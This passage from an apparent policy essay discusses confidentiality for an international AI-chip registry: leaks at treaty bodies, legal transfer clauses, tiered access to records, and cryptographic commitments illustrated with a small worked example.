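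Insiders at treaty bodies also leak confidential information. In 2019, internal OPCW documents about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public. An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had deliberately broken confidentiality rules. Both had already left, so the organisation could no longer discipline them in the ordinary way. Supporters of the leaks argued that they exposed suppressed doubts, which the OPCW denied. Russia used the documents to attack the investigation's findings.

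The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran regularly reach journalists within hours of going to member states. The agency still operates, but companies should assume that a document with dozens of government readers will become public. Far fewer people read the detailed plant accounts. Few outsiders would know if a spy had copied them, so the absence of a well-known leak is only weak evidence that they are safe.

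The most damaging case involved espionage. In early 1999, press reports revealed that American intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The inspectors had already left before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Iraq did not let UN inspectors return for almost four years. Iraq had obstructed inspections long before the reports, so they were not the only reason it kept inspectors out. But they confirmed that inspections could be used for spying, which any state would suspect if foreigners asked for the addresses of its data halls. The UN's replacement inspectorate employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments, and a treaty body for AI chips should do the same.

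### Putting the transfer in the original law

The simplest remedy is a transfer clause in the law that creates the registry. The clause should name the treaty body, list the facts that officials may send, limit the use of those facts to checking compliance, and require the form to carry the same warning. Naming only "international partners" would be too vague, because companies could not tell whether that meant inspectors or a foreign trade ministry. Lawmakers should also require officials to send the data, as the American chemical law does, because if the law merely allowed it, a later government could quietly stop the declarations.

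The U.S. Code's *Exemption from disclosure*, another provision of the defence production laws, forbids officials to make certain filings public but lists exceptions, including legal proceedings and requests from Congress. A compute registry law could include the treaty body in a similar list. Companies would still have to trust future legislators not to weaken that protection. The National Academies' *Practice 8* notes that the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 created an exception to the confidentiality of federal education statistics.

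Different readers also need different amounts of detail. For Birch's entry, the law could set access as follows.

| Reader | What the reader would see |
|---|---|
| Public | The national total, rounded, and how much of it officials have counted |
| Other member states | Totals by region and size of cluster, merged where they would identify a company |
| Named treaty inspectors | Alder's address, Birch's name and 5,000 H100s |
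| Inspectors visiting Alder's hall | Serial numbers and network links, on a computer that stays in the country |

EIA already plans controlled access to some of its confidential records, and says it has sought comments on the security agreements that researchers would sign before using individual survey responses. PolicyRisk's *EIA Invites Input on Securing Sensitive Energy Data* reports that users would have to work at EIA's headquarters, complete training, sign a non-disclosure agreement and affirm that they are US citizens. The on-site work and training requirements would suit treaty inspectors well, but the citizenship rule would exclude most of them.

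### Sealed records

A state may be unwilling to hand over its site list at first, while other states fear that it will change the list later. A cryptographic commitment can help. The state publishes a number calculated from each record. Outsiders can't read the record from this number, but they can later use it to check whether the state has changed the record. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten of Princeton University proposed that North Korea could declare its nuclear weapons this way, committing to the full list at the start and revealing it in stages as talks progressed.

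One type of commitment also lets outsiders check a total. Let *m* be the number of chips in a hall, in thousands, and *r* a secret random number. The seal is the remainder after dividing

2ᵐ × 3ʳ

by 23. Alder's hall has *m* = 5, and officials pick *r* = 4. The product is 32 × 81 = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16. For a second hall with 3,000 chips and *r* = 2, the product is 8 × 9 = 72, and the remainder is 3. The state publishes 16 and 3.

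It then declares a total of 8,000 chips and reveals that the random numbers add up to 6. The treaty body calculates 2⁸ × 3⁶ = 186,624, which leaves a remainder of 2. Multiplying the two published seals gives 16 × 3 = 48, which also leaves 2. The total therefore matches the sealed records, and the treaty body has not learned how many chips are in either hall.

These numbers are too small for real use. The state could later claim that Alder's hall had only 2,000 chips, because 2² × 3³ = 108 also leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. Real systems replace 23 with a prime number hundreds of digits long and choose the two base numbers so that nobody can find a second answer in practice. They also need a proof that no sealed number is negative. Otherwise the state could lower its total by inventing a hall with "minus 2,000" chips.

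Inspectors could pick sealed entries at random, have the state open them, and visit the sites the same week. With 200 entries and 20 openings a year, a given entry would have about a 41 per cent chance of being opened at least once in five years. The state would reveal its list only gradually, but it could not revise the unopened entries after seeing which ones the inspectors chose.

The seal guarantees only that a record has not changed. If Birch lied before officials sealed its entry, the sealed entry is false, and a hall missing from the register has no entry to check. A state could also refuse to open an entry, or claim to have lost the random number needed to open it, so the treaty should treat either as a breach. Sealing does not remove the need for a transfer clause, because opening a sealed EIA record for an inspector would disclose an identifiable answer, just as posting the form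 to Vienna would.

### Does secrecy make reports more honest?

Congress found in CIPSEA that declining trust in confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and less complete. This is sensible, because Birch risks little by reporting its 5,000 chips to an office that keeps the figure confidential. If competitors will see the figure, Birch has a reason to delay, round down or divide the chips among subsidiaries. The Texas developers' behaviour fits this reasoning, since most answered in private and very few agreed to publish. But they also needed a grid connection, so the audit cannot show how many would have answered without the promise of secrecy.

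American emissions reports and Britain's ownership register are evidence to the contrary. Companies filed in large numbers even though the entries were public, and outsiders used the entries to find errors. Without public data, outside researchers have to guess. In *Information is Power* (2026), which argues for compulsory reporting of data centres' energy use, Americans for Responsible Innovation cites estimates of the electricity behind one chatbot query that range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. Some of that spread comes from differences in method, but the group also blames a shortage of original data.

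Addresses, customers and serial numbers are probably worth keeping secret, because publishing them could do real harm and inspectors can check them. The case for secrecy is much weaker for facts about the registry's own work. The Defense Production Act protects what companies told the Bureau in 2024, but the number of letters the Bureau sent is not a company's secret. A registry could publish its response rate, number of site visits and error rate without exposing Birch or any other company, so officials who refused to release them would be protecting themselves.
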